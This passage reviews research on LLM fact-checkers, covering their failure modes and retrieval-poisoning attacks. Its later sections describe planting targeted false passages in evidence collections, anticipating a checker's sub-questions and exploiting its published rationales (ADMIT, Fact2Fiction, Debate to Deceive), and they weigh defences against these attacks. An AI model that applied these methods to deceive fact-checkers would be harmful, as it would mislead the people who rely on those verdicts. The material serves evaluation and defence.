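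Smaller models can be stricter still. In a test with constructed claims, *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) found that phi4 and Llama 3.2 accepted none of the true new facts that came without a source. With a source, phi4 accepted 99% and Llama 3.2 65%. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes similar scepticism towards unusual but genuine events. In one case, the model wrongly flagged a video partly because it treated 29 February 2024 as a nonexistent date.

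Retrieved documents largely solved this problem in the Duke experiment. The average score for true stories rose to 9.3, and more than half of them got the maximum.

### Documents that make false stories look better

Retrieval also raised the scores of the false stories. Chen and colleagues suggest that the documents distract the model or that it gives them the wrong weight. Part of the rise probably occurs simply because the documents confirm the details the generator left true.

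Retrieval still improved the AUC-ROC, because the documents helped the checkers separate true stories from false ones. At a fixed cutoff, however, more false stories would probably have passed as true.

Several copies of one report can inflate a checker's confidence further. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles, often because both outlets had used the same agency story. They then tested whether models treat copies as independent confirmation, using constructed reports of 80 false claims about invented people. Phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. When it could also answer "unsure", acceptance rose from 33% to 96%, so the effect isn't explained by forcing the model to choose.

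Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the claims after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% with one report and 76% with three copies, a difference that could be chance. It accepted none when a note explained that all three copies came from one wire story. The same note barely affected phi4, which still accepted 82%.

The models could not have known that these claims were false, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. The experiment therefore measures how much weight the models give to repetition. If a generator altered one detail of a real news story, copies of an accurate agency report would mostly confirm the parts that were still true.

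### The right topic without the deciding detail

A search often finds documents on the right subject that don't contain the fact in question. The correct verdict is then "not enough information". Pavlíček and colleagues tested a checker on 65 Wikipedia claims with this label. For 39 of them, the small collection of passages contained nothing on the subject, and the checker got only one wrong. For the other 26, it contained passages that belonged to a closely related claim, and the checker got 15 wrong.

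With all of Wikipedia available, the checker got 51 of the 65 claims wrong, and it classified 48 of those 51 as supported or refuted. The researchers didn't check whether the retrieved pages justified those verdicts, so some of the labels may be wrong. The contrast within the small collection is harder to explain by wrong labels.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a second study from the same group, deliberately removed the deciding evidence. For each of 300 AVeriTeC claims, the model received only similarly worded passages that annotators had written for other claims. Qwen 3.5 9B still gave a definite verdict on 43 claims (14%) and the 27B version on 21 (7%). Most of these verdicts matched the official ones (27 of 43 for the 9B model and 17 of 21 for the 27B). The models may have remembered the answers, or a passage may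 have happened to be relevant.

Some definite verdicts rested on irrelevant evidence. A multi-role version of the checker rejected the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, based on a passage about an unrelated statement from a prank website called React 365. The passage and the claim had only the number in common.

### Gaps in the sources

When the documents don't mention a detail, a checker can wrongly treat the gap as evidence for or against the claim. In the test with the deciding evidence removed, Qwen 3.5 9B called 32 claims refuted and 11 supported, although the sample contained equal numbers of claims with each label.

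The Iranian election story shows the opposite error. Its round-five version scored 9.17, although the checker's rationale objected that other sources didn't give the Abadan collapse as the cause of the protests. That objection probably understated the conflict, because the reports the search found in round three gave a different cause. If the search found them again in round five, the checker treated a contradiction as an omission.

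How much a lack of reports counts against a claim depends on the event. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* describes a video claiming that an asteroid had struck the Moon. The checker found no credible reports and correctly rejected the claim. This was reasonable because such an impact would be news everywhere, but the same reasoning would lead a checker to reject a true story about Marrowby's library that only the local paper had covered.

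*LLMpedia* (2026), which has a language model write encyclopedia articles and checks their statements, tries to prevent this error with a strict rule. The checker may answer "refuted" only if a passage contradicts the claim, and must answer "insufficient" if the evidence doesn't address it. The rule protects true claims that few sources reported, but it would also stop the checker from rejecting the asteroid story on the grounds that nobody had reported it.

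### When the model's prior belief wins

A checker may also receive the right evidence and stick to what it believed before. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested this in seven models. They first asked each model for a verdict several times without evidence. They called the model confident about a claim if it always gave the same verdict. They then added evidence that contradicted the model's belief and measured two rates:

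- The **correction rate** is the share of initially wrong verdicts that become right when the model gets correct evidence.
- The **persistence rate** is the share of initially right verdicts that stay right when the model gets misleading evidence.

margin = correction rate + persistence rate − 1

A model with a correction rate of 60% and a persistence rate of 70% changes its answer 60% of the time when given correct evidence and 30% of the time when given misleading evidence, so its margin is +0.30. The claims and the correct evidence came from real fact-checking collections, but GPT-4o wrote the misleading evidence by replacing names in the correct evidence or changing its meaning.

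These are the results for five of the models on claims about which they were confident, with the margin computed from the two rates:

| Model | Correction rate | Persistence rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.8% | 71.7% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.7% | 56.3% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 50.6% | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.7% | 40.2% | −0.35 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8% | 30.0% | −0.39 |

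Each of the seven models corrected fewer than half of its confident errors when it had the right evidence. They corrected a larger share of their errors when their initial answers had varied, with DeepSeek-V3 correcting 67% and GPT-4o mini 58%.

A low persistence rate is less clearly a failure. A checker asked to judge by a single document is arguably right to follow it, even if the document is false. For news after the knowledge cutoff, the model also usually has no reliable knowledge to weigh against the document.

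Sun and colleagues separately tested true news that looks implausible, with 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 from Wikipedia's current-events pages. They kept only claims that the models had wrongly rejected when given no evidence. Given the correct source, Llama 3 8B still rejected 3%, DeepSeek-V3 43% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 74%, so retrieval doesn't always correct the error. But every claim is true, so a model that accepted everything would get a perfect score. Llama's 3% may partly reflect a tendency to accept claims, since it was also the most easily misled of the seven models in the other test.

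### Evidence in weaker languages

Models can also misjudge evidence because they handle its language poorly. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) tested two small models from 2024 on 190 claims in each of four languages. The evidence for each claim was its professional fact-check, from which GPT-4o mini had removed sentences that revealed the verdict. The table gives accuracy with this evidence intact, along with results for Greek and Romanian claims that Shah machine-translated into English.

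| Language of the claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, translated | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, translated | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Translation brought Llama much of the way back to its English level, so much of its trouble with Greek and Romanian claims probably came from the language rather than the content. The exact figures need some care because some wrong verdicts seem to have counted as correct. Shah counted only "refuted" as a correct verdict, but Llama's 70.5% in German corresponds to 134 of 190 claims, and only 109 German claims carry that label.

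Shah also damaged the evidence artificially. Deleting 40% of the most relevant sentences cut Llama's accuracy in English from 80.0% to 55.8%. Making misleading changes to the same proportion cut it to 22.1%, and changing 70% cut it to 16.8%. These drops show how much the verdict depends on a few sentences, but they don't all reflect poor judgement. If the deciding sentence is gone, "not enough evidence" is a reasonable answer, and if it has been changed to agree with the claim, a careful reader without other sources might accept the claim too.

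### Right reasoning, wrong verdict

Sometimes a model reads the evidence correctly but then gives the wrong verdict. One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the prosperity of the country. The search found the sentence that refutes it, and Qwen 3.5 9B concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. A program that checks verdicts against the passages detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

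Pavlíček and colleagues examined 33 claims that received no definite verdict even though the complete evidence was available. For 15 of them, the model itself gave no definite verdict, for example because a passage calling a film science fiction didn't rule out that it was also horror. For the other 18, the model gave a definite verdict but the program overrode it. Some of the program's rules were crude. One required extra proof whenever a claim seemed to report someone's words, and it treated the noun "states" in a claim about Nigerian revenue as a verb of speaking.

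The mismatch between reasoning and verdict extends beyond one small model. When ten models judged the same evidence, eight gave at least one verdict that contradicted every passage assessment they were reasonably confident in. There were 27 such verdicts, and in 19 of these cases the assessments pointed to the correct label, so deriving the verdict from them would often have given the right answer.

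### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

If checkers misread their evidence, asking them to reason before they answer should help. Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on the last-round false stories. They took ten answers per story and used either the average score or the most common one:

| Method | AUC-ROC without search | AUC-ROC with Google |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score, most common | 48.4% | 80.4% |
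| Direct score, average | 48.6% | 84.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, most common | 49.7% | 81.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, average | 47.9% | 86.2% |

With Google and averaged scores, reasoning raised the result from 84.7% to 86.2%. Without search, the result fell from 48.6% to 47.9%, and all four methods performed close to guessing. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps mainly by using retrieved information better. This is plausible, since a model can't work out facts such as the date of an election by reasoning alone.

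However, the gain is small. The standard error of an AUC-ROC near 85% on this many stories is about 1.4 points, although the difference between the methods is somewhat more reliable than that because both were tested on the same stories. In the main experiment, 100 direct answers per story gave 86.1% without any reasoning. Averaging made more difference than reasoning did, probably because an average reflects the model's uncertainty. For example, if a story gets nine scores of 9 and one of 4, the average is 8.5, while the most common score is still 9.

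### More roles or a larger model

Developers can also use more computation to reach a verdict, by using a larger model, asking the same model several times, or dividing the work among several roles. The second study by Pavlíček and colleagues compared these options on 300 AVeriTeC claims. For each claim, every system received the same evidence, which mixed the annotators' answers with irrelevant passages. None of the systems could search.

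In the multi-role version, called a Tribunal, two roles propose quotations that support or refute the claim. A program checks that the quotations are genuine, and an auditor judges what each one establishes without knowing which side it was meant to help. The program then derives a verdict from the quotations that pass, or gives no verdict.

| System | Correct verdicts (of 300) | Definite verdicts | Share of these that were correct |
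|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, asked once | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, asked once | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B, asked once | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, majority of five | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| Tribunal, Qwen 3.5 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% |

The larger models did worse because they more often declined to decide. One true claim named two men who had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men, and only the 9B model accepted it as sufficient. The researchers had developed their instructions with the 9B model, compressed all the models to save memory and switched off their reasoning output, so a larger model might do better under other conditions.

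These results seem to conflict with those of Sun and colleagues, who found that larger Llama 3 models weighed evidence better, with a margin of +0.50 for the 70B version. But their main test allowed only true or false verdicts, and a larger model may understand the evidence better and still lose points when it can decline to answer.

The Tribunal lost points for the same reason. It gave no verdict on 132 claims, 63 of which the 9B model had judged correctly on its own. One was the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. The evidence put the share between 8.2% and 10.9%, and three single models rejected the claim, but every Tribunal abstained because a rule required the claim to state the period the figures covered.

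The Tribunal was more useful as a second opinion. When its definite verdicts replaced those of the 9B model, the total rose from 186 to 195. Asking the 9B model five times with the passages in a different order gave almost the same total, 196. Both options used about five times as many tokens as a single reading.

### Finding out which failure occurred

The cause of a wrong verdict is rarely clear from the verdict alone, but a tester can often find it by changing one thing and running the item again. Each version needs several runs because verdicts can change even when the inputs are identical. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated one of their tests with the same inputs, 20 of the 293 verdicts changed.

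| Suspected failure | What to change or compare | Result that points to this failure |
|---|---|---|
| True news looks implausible | Run a true item with and without the correct evidence | The score is low without the evidence and high with it |
| The documents lack the deciding detail | Add the passage that contains it | The verdict becomes correct |
| The checker treats a gap as support or refutation | Remove the deciding passage and keep the others on the topic | The verdict stays definite instead of changing to "not enough information" |
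| Related documents make a false item look true | Add documents that confirm only its true details | The false item's score rises |
| The checker counts copies as confirmation | Keep one copy of each report | Confidence falls although no information is lost |
| Prior belief overrides the evidence | Ask several times without evidence, then supply the correct evidence | The same wrong verdict persists |
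| Evidence overrides a correct belief | Ask without evidence, then supply an altered document | A correct verdict becomes wrong |
| The model handles the language poorly | Translate the claim and the evidence | The verdict becomes correct |
| The verdict contradicts the reasoning | Compare the verdict with the model's assessment of each passage | The assessments point to a different label |
| A later rule overturns a correct verdict | Save the verdict before and after the rule applies | Only the earlier verdict is correct |
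| The checker is too cautious | Supply complete evidence and examine the model's own verdict | The model still answers "not enough information" |

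## False articles planted among the evidence

In most of the tests so far, the documents were genuine and the adversary wrote or reworded the item being checked. When the adversary instead plants false text among the evidence, a checker can reach a wrong verdict even if it reads the documents correctly. For example, it may find forged council minutes recording a doubled library budget in Marrowby and accept the budget claim because it treats the forgery as reliable, or gives it more weight than the real minutes. Planted evidence can also displace genuine evidence. If the checker reads only five documents and one is forged, a genuine page drops out of the list. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how many planted documents reached the checker and whether any genuine ones remained.

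### An early demonstration on FEVER

Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, used Grover, the 2019 news generator, to write ten articles for each FEVER claim. They added the resulting 995,829 passages to FEVER's 5.4 million Wikipedia passages, so Grover had written about 16% of the enlarged collection. They then measured the accuracy of three leading FEVER checkers on claims with the correct label "refuted" or "not enough information":

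| Evidence available | CorefBERT | KGAT | MLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 73.1% | 70.8% | 75.9% |
| Wikipedia and one planted sentence | 34.8% | 34.1% | 60.9% |
| Wikipedia and any number of planted sentences | 28.6% | 29.0% | 51.9% |
| Planted text only | 21.2% | 23.4% | 29.1% |

Adding a single planted sentence caused most of the drop in accuracy for CorefBERT and KGAT. Little of the drop came from crowding out other evidence, because adding random Wikipedia sentences instead lowered accuracy by only about 7%.

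Accuracy fell most on claims labelled "not enough information". CorefBERT's accuracy on them fell from 72% to 18%, compared with 74% to 40% on refuted claims. Some of those errors are debatable, because in FEVER the label means that the collection contains nothing that settles the claim, and this may no longer be true once someone has added an article supporting it. A checker with no reason to doubt the article would then be following the rules of the task by marking the claim as supported.

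Du and colleagues also added 74 million ordinary news articles that shared keywords with the claims. CorefBERT's accuracy fell only to 70.4%. The search selected sentences from these articles far less often than from Grover's, which suggests that text written for a particular claim is much more dangerous than a large volume of loosely related text.

### Five passages in five million

Later attacks use far less planted text. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) limits the attacker to between one and five passages per claim, each of at most 50 words. The attacker can't see the checker's model, its retriever or its sources. The team tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both 2024), on 100 claims each from FEVER, SciFact, Climate-FEVER and HealthVer (a collection of medical claims). An attack counted as successful only if it switched the verdict between "supported" and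 "refuted". The team apparently didn't require the original verdict to be correct, so a few successful attacks may have corrected a wrong verdict.

The headline average success rate of 86% appears to come from the setting with five planted passages and a checker that reads only five passages. The search found nearly all the planted passages, so the checker read little or no genuine evidence.

The results with ten passages are more informative, because at least five of the ten were genuine. With five planted, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against open models, 67% against reasoning models and 65% against commercial ones. GPT-4o's results show how much depends on the number planted:

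| Collection | One planted, ten read | Three planted, ten read | Five planted, ten read |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 44% | 59% | 63% |
| HealthVer | 21% | 54% | 59% |
| SciFact | 48% | 72% | 82% |
| Climate-FEVER | 40% | 57% | 67% |

Wu and colleagues describe the attack as needing only 0.93 planted passages per million, or five in a collection of 5.4 million. That rate applies only to FEVER and Climate-FEVER, which both use Wikipedia. SciFact and HealthVer have between 5,000 and 7,000 passages, so the rate there is closer to one in a thousand.

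Even for Wikipedia, the poisoning rate is a poor measure of how hard the attack is. Almost all of the 5.4 million passages are about something else, so a planted passage has to outrank only the few on the same subject. If it reaches the top five, it makes up a fifth of the passages the model reads, despite being only one of the millions in the collection. Doubling the collection with articles about other towns would halve the poisoning rate but would not make a checker of Marrowby news any safer.

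What the model learned in training matters more. On FEVER, the attack succeeded 52% of the time when GPT-4o's answer without search, its answer with genuine evidence and the correct label all agreed. It succeeded 98% of the time when all three were "not enough information". Breaking news tends to fall into the second group because it isn't in the model's training data and few outlets have reported it yet.

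### Voting among the passages

If planted passages are outnumbered, or at least balanced, by genuine ones, a vote might seem a natural defence. Wu and colleagues tested three ways of combining the ten passages, five of them planted. The table gives the attack's success rate against GPT-4o:

| Collection | No defence | Vote by passage | Vote by group | Groups plus the model's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
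| FEVER | 63% | 93% | 54% | 33% |
| HealthVer | 59% | 78% | 43% | 47% |
| SciFact | 82% | 98% | 52% | 62% |
| Climate-FEVER | 67% | 87% | 48% | 43% |

Having the model judge each passage separately and then counting the verdicts gave worse results on every collection. This was probably because many genuine passages didn't settle the claim on their own, while each planted one did. Judging passages one at a time also prevents the model from detecting conflicts between them.

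Sorting similar passages into three groups and giving each group one vote helped, presumably because several planted passages then counted only once. In the last method, the model also writes down what it knows, adds that to the groups and follows the group it is most confident about. This nearly halved the attack's success rate on FEVER, whose claims often concern well-known facts, but was less effective than group voting on the medical and scientific claims. It would probably offer little protection for news from after the model's knowledge cutoff.

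Filters that look for unnatural or machine-written text failed to separate planted passages from genuine ones. None of these tests gave the checker a passage's publisher or date, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge real systems can use. A human fact-checker would probably ask where council minutes came from before judging them.

### When the planted passage is the only evidence

An attack can appear to succeed almost every time when the checker has nothing else to read. In *Debate to Deceive*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) generated false passages through a debate between two language models, one defending the correct label and the other the opposite. When given each claim with its false passage, Qwen3-32B returned the label the attacker wanted in 98.8% of 800 trials. The claims came from the same four collections as ADMIT's.

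Qwen3-32B could not search and was given no genuine documents. Huang and colleagues argue that this resembles a deployed checker that finds planted text but no rebuttal. Such cases do occur, but the result should then be compared with ADMIT's 98% on claims without useful evidence, not its 65% to 80% with genuine passages present. Huang and colleagues also estimate that in 23.5% of trials the model would have given the attacker's target label after reading the claim alone. Excluding those trials left the success rate at 99.0%.

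The researchers repeated the 800 trials with a defence that checks whether a text has hijacked the model's instructions. It blocked no attacks, which is unsurprising because the passages made arguments rather than giving commands. Only 24 attacks failed across both sets of trials. In 11 of those, the generator had declined to argue for an obviously false health claim.

### Checkers that split the claim

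An agentic checker can search for more evidence when its first results seem doubtful, but planted passages can still mislead it. Wu and colleagues also attacked a simple agent that alternates between searching and reasoning. Depending on the collection, they succeeded on 37% to 65% of claims with one planted passage per claim and on 88% to 94% with five.

Splitting a claim into sub-questions helps against cruder attacks. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a satirical story that Sean Connery wrote a letter turning down an Apple commercial. An attacker might plant text saying that the letter existed. A checker that also asks where the story first appeared will run a separate search, find the satirical website and have good reason to reject the claim. The planted text is unlikely to turn up in that search, and it wouldn't answer the question if it did.

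He and colleagues tested this on DEFAME and on InFact, which writes its sub-questions before searching. Both ran on GPT-4o mini (July 2024). For each checker, the researchers kept only the AVeriTeC claims it had correctly supported or refuted, about 270. Each claim has its own collection of 823 documents on average, so planting 1% means adding about eight short texts. That is a far higher rate than ADMIT's 0.93 per million, but only about three more texts than ADMIT's maximum of five.

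An earlier attack called PoisonedRAG targets only the main claim. With 8% planted, it reversed 57.4% of the verdicts of a simple checker that searches once with the whole claim, but only 42.4% of DEFAME's and 45.3% of InFact's. *Fact2Fiction* instead anticipates the sub-questions and plants text for each:

| Planted text, relative to genuine documents | DEFAME, PoisonedRAG | DEFAME, *Fact2Fiction* | InFact, PoisonedRAG | InFact, *Fact2Fiction* |
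|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33.5% | 42.4% | 35.8% | 46.0% |
| 2% | 40.9% | 52.0% | 43.1% | 54.5% |
| 4% | 45.0% | 58.4% | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| 8% | 42.4% | 63.6% | 45.3% | 59.9% |

The gain on DEFAME ranges from 8.9 to 21.2 percentage points. Against the simple checker, the new attack had a 65.7% success rate when 8% of the articles were planted, so splitting the claim gave DEFAME and InFact only a small advantage once the attacker expected it. These rates count only complete reversals. If other wrong verdicts, such as "not enough evidence", are included, about three-quarters were wrong at the same level of planting.

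The share of planted text in a checker's retrieved evidence doesn't predict very well how many of its verdicts will reverse. Under PoisonedRAG at 8%, planted text made up 84% of what DEFAME retrieved, and 42% of its verdicts reversed. Under *Fact2Fiction* at 1%, it made up 25% of what InFact retrieved, and 46% reversed. A few planted texts on the deciding question can evidently reverse as many verdicts as a large number on the claim in general.

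### What published rationales give away

The *Fact2Fiction* attacker first submits the claim to the checker and reads the rationale. From it, the attacker learns which evidence the planted text has to contradict and which sub-questions mattered most to the verdict. Rationales also helped a generator rewrite a false story in the Duke experiment.

He and colleagues removed these two uses of the rationale one at a time. When the attacker no longer concentrated on the most important sub-questions, success on InFact with 1% planted fell from 46.0% to 33.6%, slightly below PoisonedRAG. The paper's figure of "up to" 12.4 points for the value of rationales comes from this drop. With 8% planted, the same change lowered success by only 3.0 points, because the attacker had enough text to cover every sub-question. Ignoring the checker's stated reasons when writing the planted text lowered success by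 1.5 to 6.6 points across the two checkers.

The experiment doesn't include a version with no access to the rationale, so the combined benefit is unknown. The results suggest that withholding rationales would mainly hinder attackers who can plant only a little text. With 8% planted, neither change brought the attackers' success rate below 53%. Withholding rationales would also leave readers without a way to spot a verdict that rests on a dubious page.

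The attack also depends on the checker judging the same claim twice, once before the false articles are planted and once after. A service that saved its first verdict and evidence could detect that the verdict had reversed and that the new sources had appeared only after the first check. He and colleagues didn't test this safeguard.

One defense tested was rewording the claim before checking it, so that it no longer matched what the attacker had prepared for. With 1% of the evidence planted, this lowered the attack's success rate from 42.4% to 39.4% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 39.4% on InFact. A filter that divides the retrieved texts into two clusters and discards the suspiciously similar ones worked better, lowering the rate to 26.0% on DEFAME and 26.6% on InFact.

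The filter prevented about four in ten of the reversals, so the researchers seem harsh in calling current defences ineffective. But the filter may also discard genuine evidence, because genuine reports of one event resemble each other, especially when they copy the same agency story. On DEFAME, wrong verdicts other than reversals rose from 13% to 21% of claims with the filter on. The published results don't include the filter's effect on claims that nobody has attacked.

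### Research agents that stop too soon

The checkers in these experiments mostly ran on models from 2024 and early 2025. *DRNoise* (2026) tests newer models, although they answer research questions rather than judge claims. One question asks which of several fictional suppliers held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No genuine document names the supplier, so the agent must combine certificates, delivery schedules and arrival records. Two separate sets of records lead to the right answer. The researchers then add one ordinary-looking report that names the wrong supplier and leave everything else unchanged.

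| Model | Correct without the false report | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

The GPT-5.4 agent retrieved at least some genuine records on all 100 questions. But with the false report present, it made 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete set of records on 16 questions instead of 45. It seems to have stopped searching because the false report answered the question directly. When the researchers supplied all the records at once, along with the false report, GPT-5.4 got 91 of 100 questions right, so it could usually resolve the conflict when it had the evidence.

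Telling GPT-5.4 in general terms to verify what it found raised its score from 12 to 28. Telling it specifically to check summaries against underlying records raised the score to 67, but to give that instruction, the defender would have to know what form the false document will take. GPT-5.4 scored 35 when the false answer appeared to come from an anonymous forum post, and 12 when it appeared to come from either a trade publication or an official audit.

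The design favours the false report, which states an answer directly, while the true answer has to be worked out from records. News is often different, because a genuine article may state how much the council raised the budget. The *DRNoise* variant closest to this situation replaces one set of records with a true report that also states the answer directly. GPT-5.4 scored 63 on this variant, up from 12 but still well below its score without the false report.

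### Does planted text reach real systems?

All these experiments begin with the false text already in the collection. The best-known attempt to place such text on the open web is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit for the ratings company NewsGuard. Sadeghi and Blachez found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

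Some of this material reaches sources that checkers rely on. According to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, Wikipedia contributors have regularly cited Pravda sites, and the network's content has appeared in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. How often chatbots pass on its claims is disputed.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticise the NewsGuard audit for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with those that endorsed it. In April 2025, they repeatedly put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used such a link to support the claim.

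Nearly all the links appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover, and see little evidence of successful manipulation. A fact-checker would find it hard to separate data voids from manipulation because, as the researchers acknowledge, an adversary can create a void by inventing an event that no reliable outlet has reported. Claims with little reliable coverage were also the easiest to attack in the laboratory.

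The largest audit supports the lower estimates. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, asked five leading models 6,000 questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from the propaganda, and even fewer did when the questions were ordinary ones about Ukraine.

Results are much worse when researchers deliberately look for data voids. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims with little or no mainstream coverage. Both repeated the claim in about 70% of their answers, though many of these answers attributed it to Russian sources or questioned it. Claude presented the claim as true in roughly 20% of all its answers, and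 Mistral did so in roughly 34%.

The estimates therefore differ partly because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things. Questions about data voids are rare in ordinary use, but a fact-checker may face them more often than a chatbot does, because people tend to submit claims they can't easily confirm elsewhere. The audits concern mass-produced propaganda, while the laboratory attackers wrote text for one claim at a time, and in *Fact2Fiction* for one particular checker. Low rates for the Pravda network therefore don't show that a more targeted attack would fail.

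Field studies also rarely establish whether an answer would have been different without the planted pages. GDI tested this on a small scale by blocking 191 known sites from Claude's searches. The block reduced the number of answers with pages from those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely differed between the two conditions, at 10 and 13 of 34. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit from blocking, but a story can still reach the model after its original source is blocked if other websites have repeated it.

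## Training and defending checkers with generated false news

A developer can label false stories that fool a checker and retrain it to reject similar ones. This training mainly improves how the checker compares an article with genuine documents. When some of the documents are false, the developer also needs defences that act on the documents themselves.

### Training against a generator that adapts

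Ma and colleagues built *RADAR* around DeBERTa-v3-base, a small classifier that estimates the probability that an article is true. It can't write a rationale, but retraining it takes little compute. Its own training text ends around early 2021, so that text can't include the outcome of the 2024 news in the test. The generator is a language model with about four billion parameters. The researchers trained a separate checker against each of three such models (Qwen3-4B, Gemma3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini).

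Training lasts five rounds. In each, the generator rewrites the same 500 true articles, applying one randomly chosen kind of falsification to each article, such as a wrong number or a wrong cause. The checker then trains on those 500 false articles and 500 newly drawn true ones, starting from its state at the end of the previous round.

The generator and the checker use search for different purposes. The generator receives passages similar to the true article as samples of news style. The checker receives three passages related to the article it is judging, from the same news collection the Duke team searched.

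The checker learns by minimising a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here yᵢ is 1 if article i is true and 0 if it is false, and pᵢ is the checker's probability that it is true, given the retrieved passages. For each article, one of the two terms is always zero. A true article with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while a false article with the same probability adds 2.30. A false article with a probability of 0.05 adds only 0.05, so training on it changes the checker little. Convincing falsehoods are therefore more useful for training than a larger number of obvious ones.

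DeBERTa doesn't explain its output, so *RADAR* has to construct explanations. It uses a method called integrated gradients to estimate how much each word contributed to the checker's probability. A language model then receives the five most influential words, the probability and both versions of the article. It explains why the checker probably caught the false version and suggests what to change. In the next round, the generator uses this feedback and an earlier rewrite that succeeded.

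The feedback may include errors the checker missed, because the model writing it has the true article and the checker doesn't. In an example about an explosion, the influential words were "site", "according", "inspector", "blast" and "renovation". The written reason was that the original report had called the cause unknown.

The generator's weights also change, but only through one small update per round, based on a single successful rewrite, so most of its adaptation must come from the feedback and the examples.

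### How much the adaptation adds

Ma and colleagues compared *RADAR* with two simpler ways of training the same classifier. In one-time training, a fixed generator writes 2,500 false articles and the checker trains on them once. In fixed-generator training, the checker goes through five rounds of 500, but the generator never adapts. The test set consisted of adversarial stories released by the Duke team. The table gives AUC-ROC in per cent, with retrieval:

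| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as checker, untrained | 59.43 | 55.94 | 68.39 |
| One-time training | 67.64 | 71.29 | 64.10 |
| Fixed-generator training | 71.36 | 68.30 | 69.90 |
| *RADAR* | 74.18 | 75.13 | 75.58 |
| *RADAR* without written feedback | 71.22 | 73.55 | 72.61 |
| *RADAR* without successful examples | 70.80 | 72.87 | 71.56 |
| *RADAR* without either | 66.51 | 72.49 | 71.19 |

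*RADAR* beat the better of the two simpler methods by 2.8 to 5.7 points, and removing either the feedback or the examples lowered its score with every generator.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the researchers didn't repeat the training with different random seeds. The version without feedback or examples should perform much like fixed-generator training, since only the five small updates still adapt the generator. But it scored 4.9 points lower than fixed-generator training with Qwen and 4.2 points higher with Gemma. Either the two set-ups differed in some other way, such as the generator's access to style samples, or chance can shift a score by about as much as *RADAR*'s advantage. *RADAR*'s lead with all three generators is harder to attribute to chance.

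The search settings matter about as much. Ma and colleagues tried retrieving one, three and five passages and chose three because it gave the best AUC-ROC, but they report those same scores as their main results. Choosing the number on separate stories would have given a fairer estimate. With five passages, *RADAR* scored between 68.3% and 72.1%.

Search improved *RADAR*'s score more than adaptation did. Giving the checker evidence raised the score by 7 to 15 points. Giving the generator style samples added 2 to 10 points when the checker also had evidence, perhaps because the samples made the false articles harder to tell from real news by tone alone.

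For the transfer test, GPT-5.3 Instant (2026) wrote a new set of false stories. *RADAR*'s three checkers scored between 69.20% and 69.59% on these, 3.1 to 5.3 points above the better of the simpler methods. This is good evidence that the checkers had learned more than the patterns of one small generator. It is weaker evidence about how they would perform against an adversary who knows the checker, because GPT-5.3 Instant received no feedback from them. A harder test would be to freeze the finished checker and run a new feedback loop against it.

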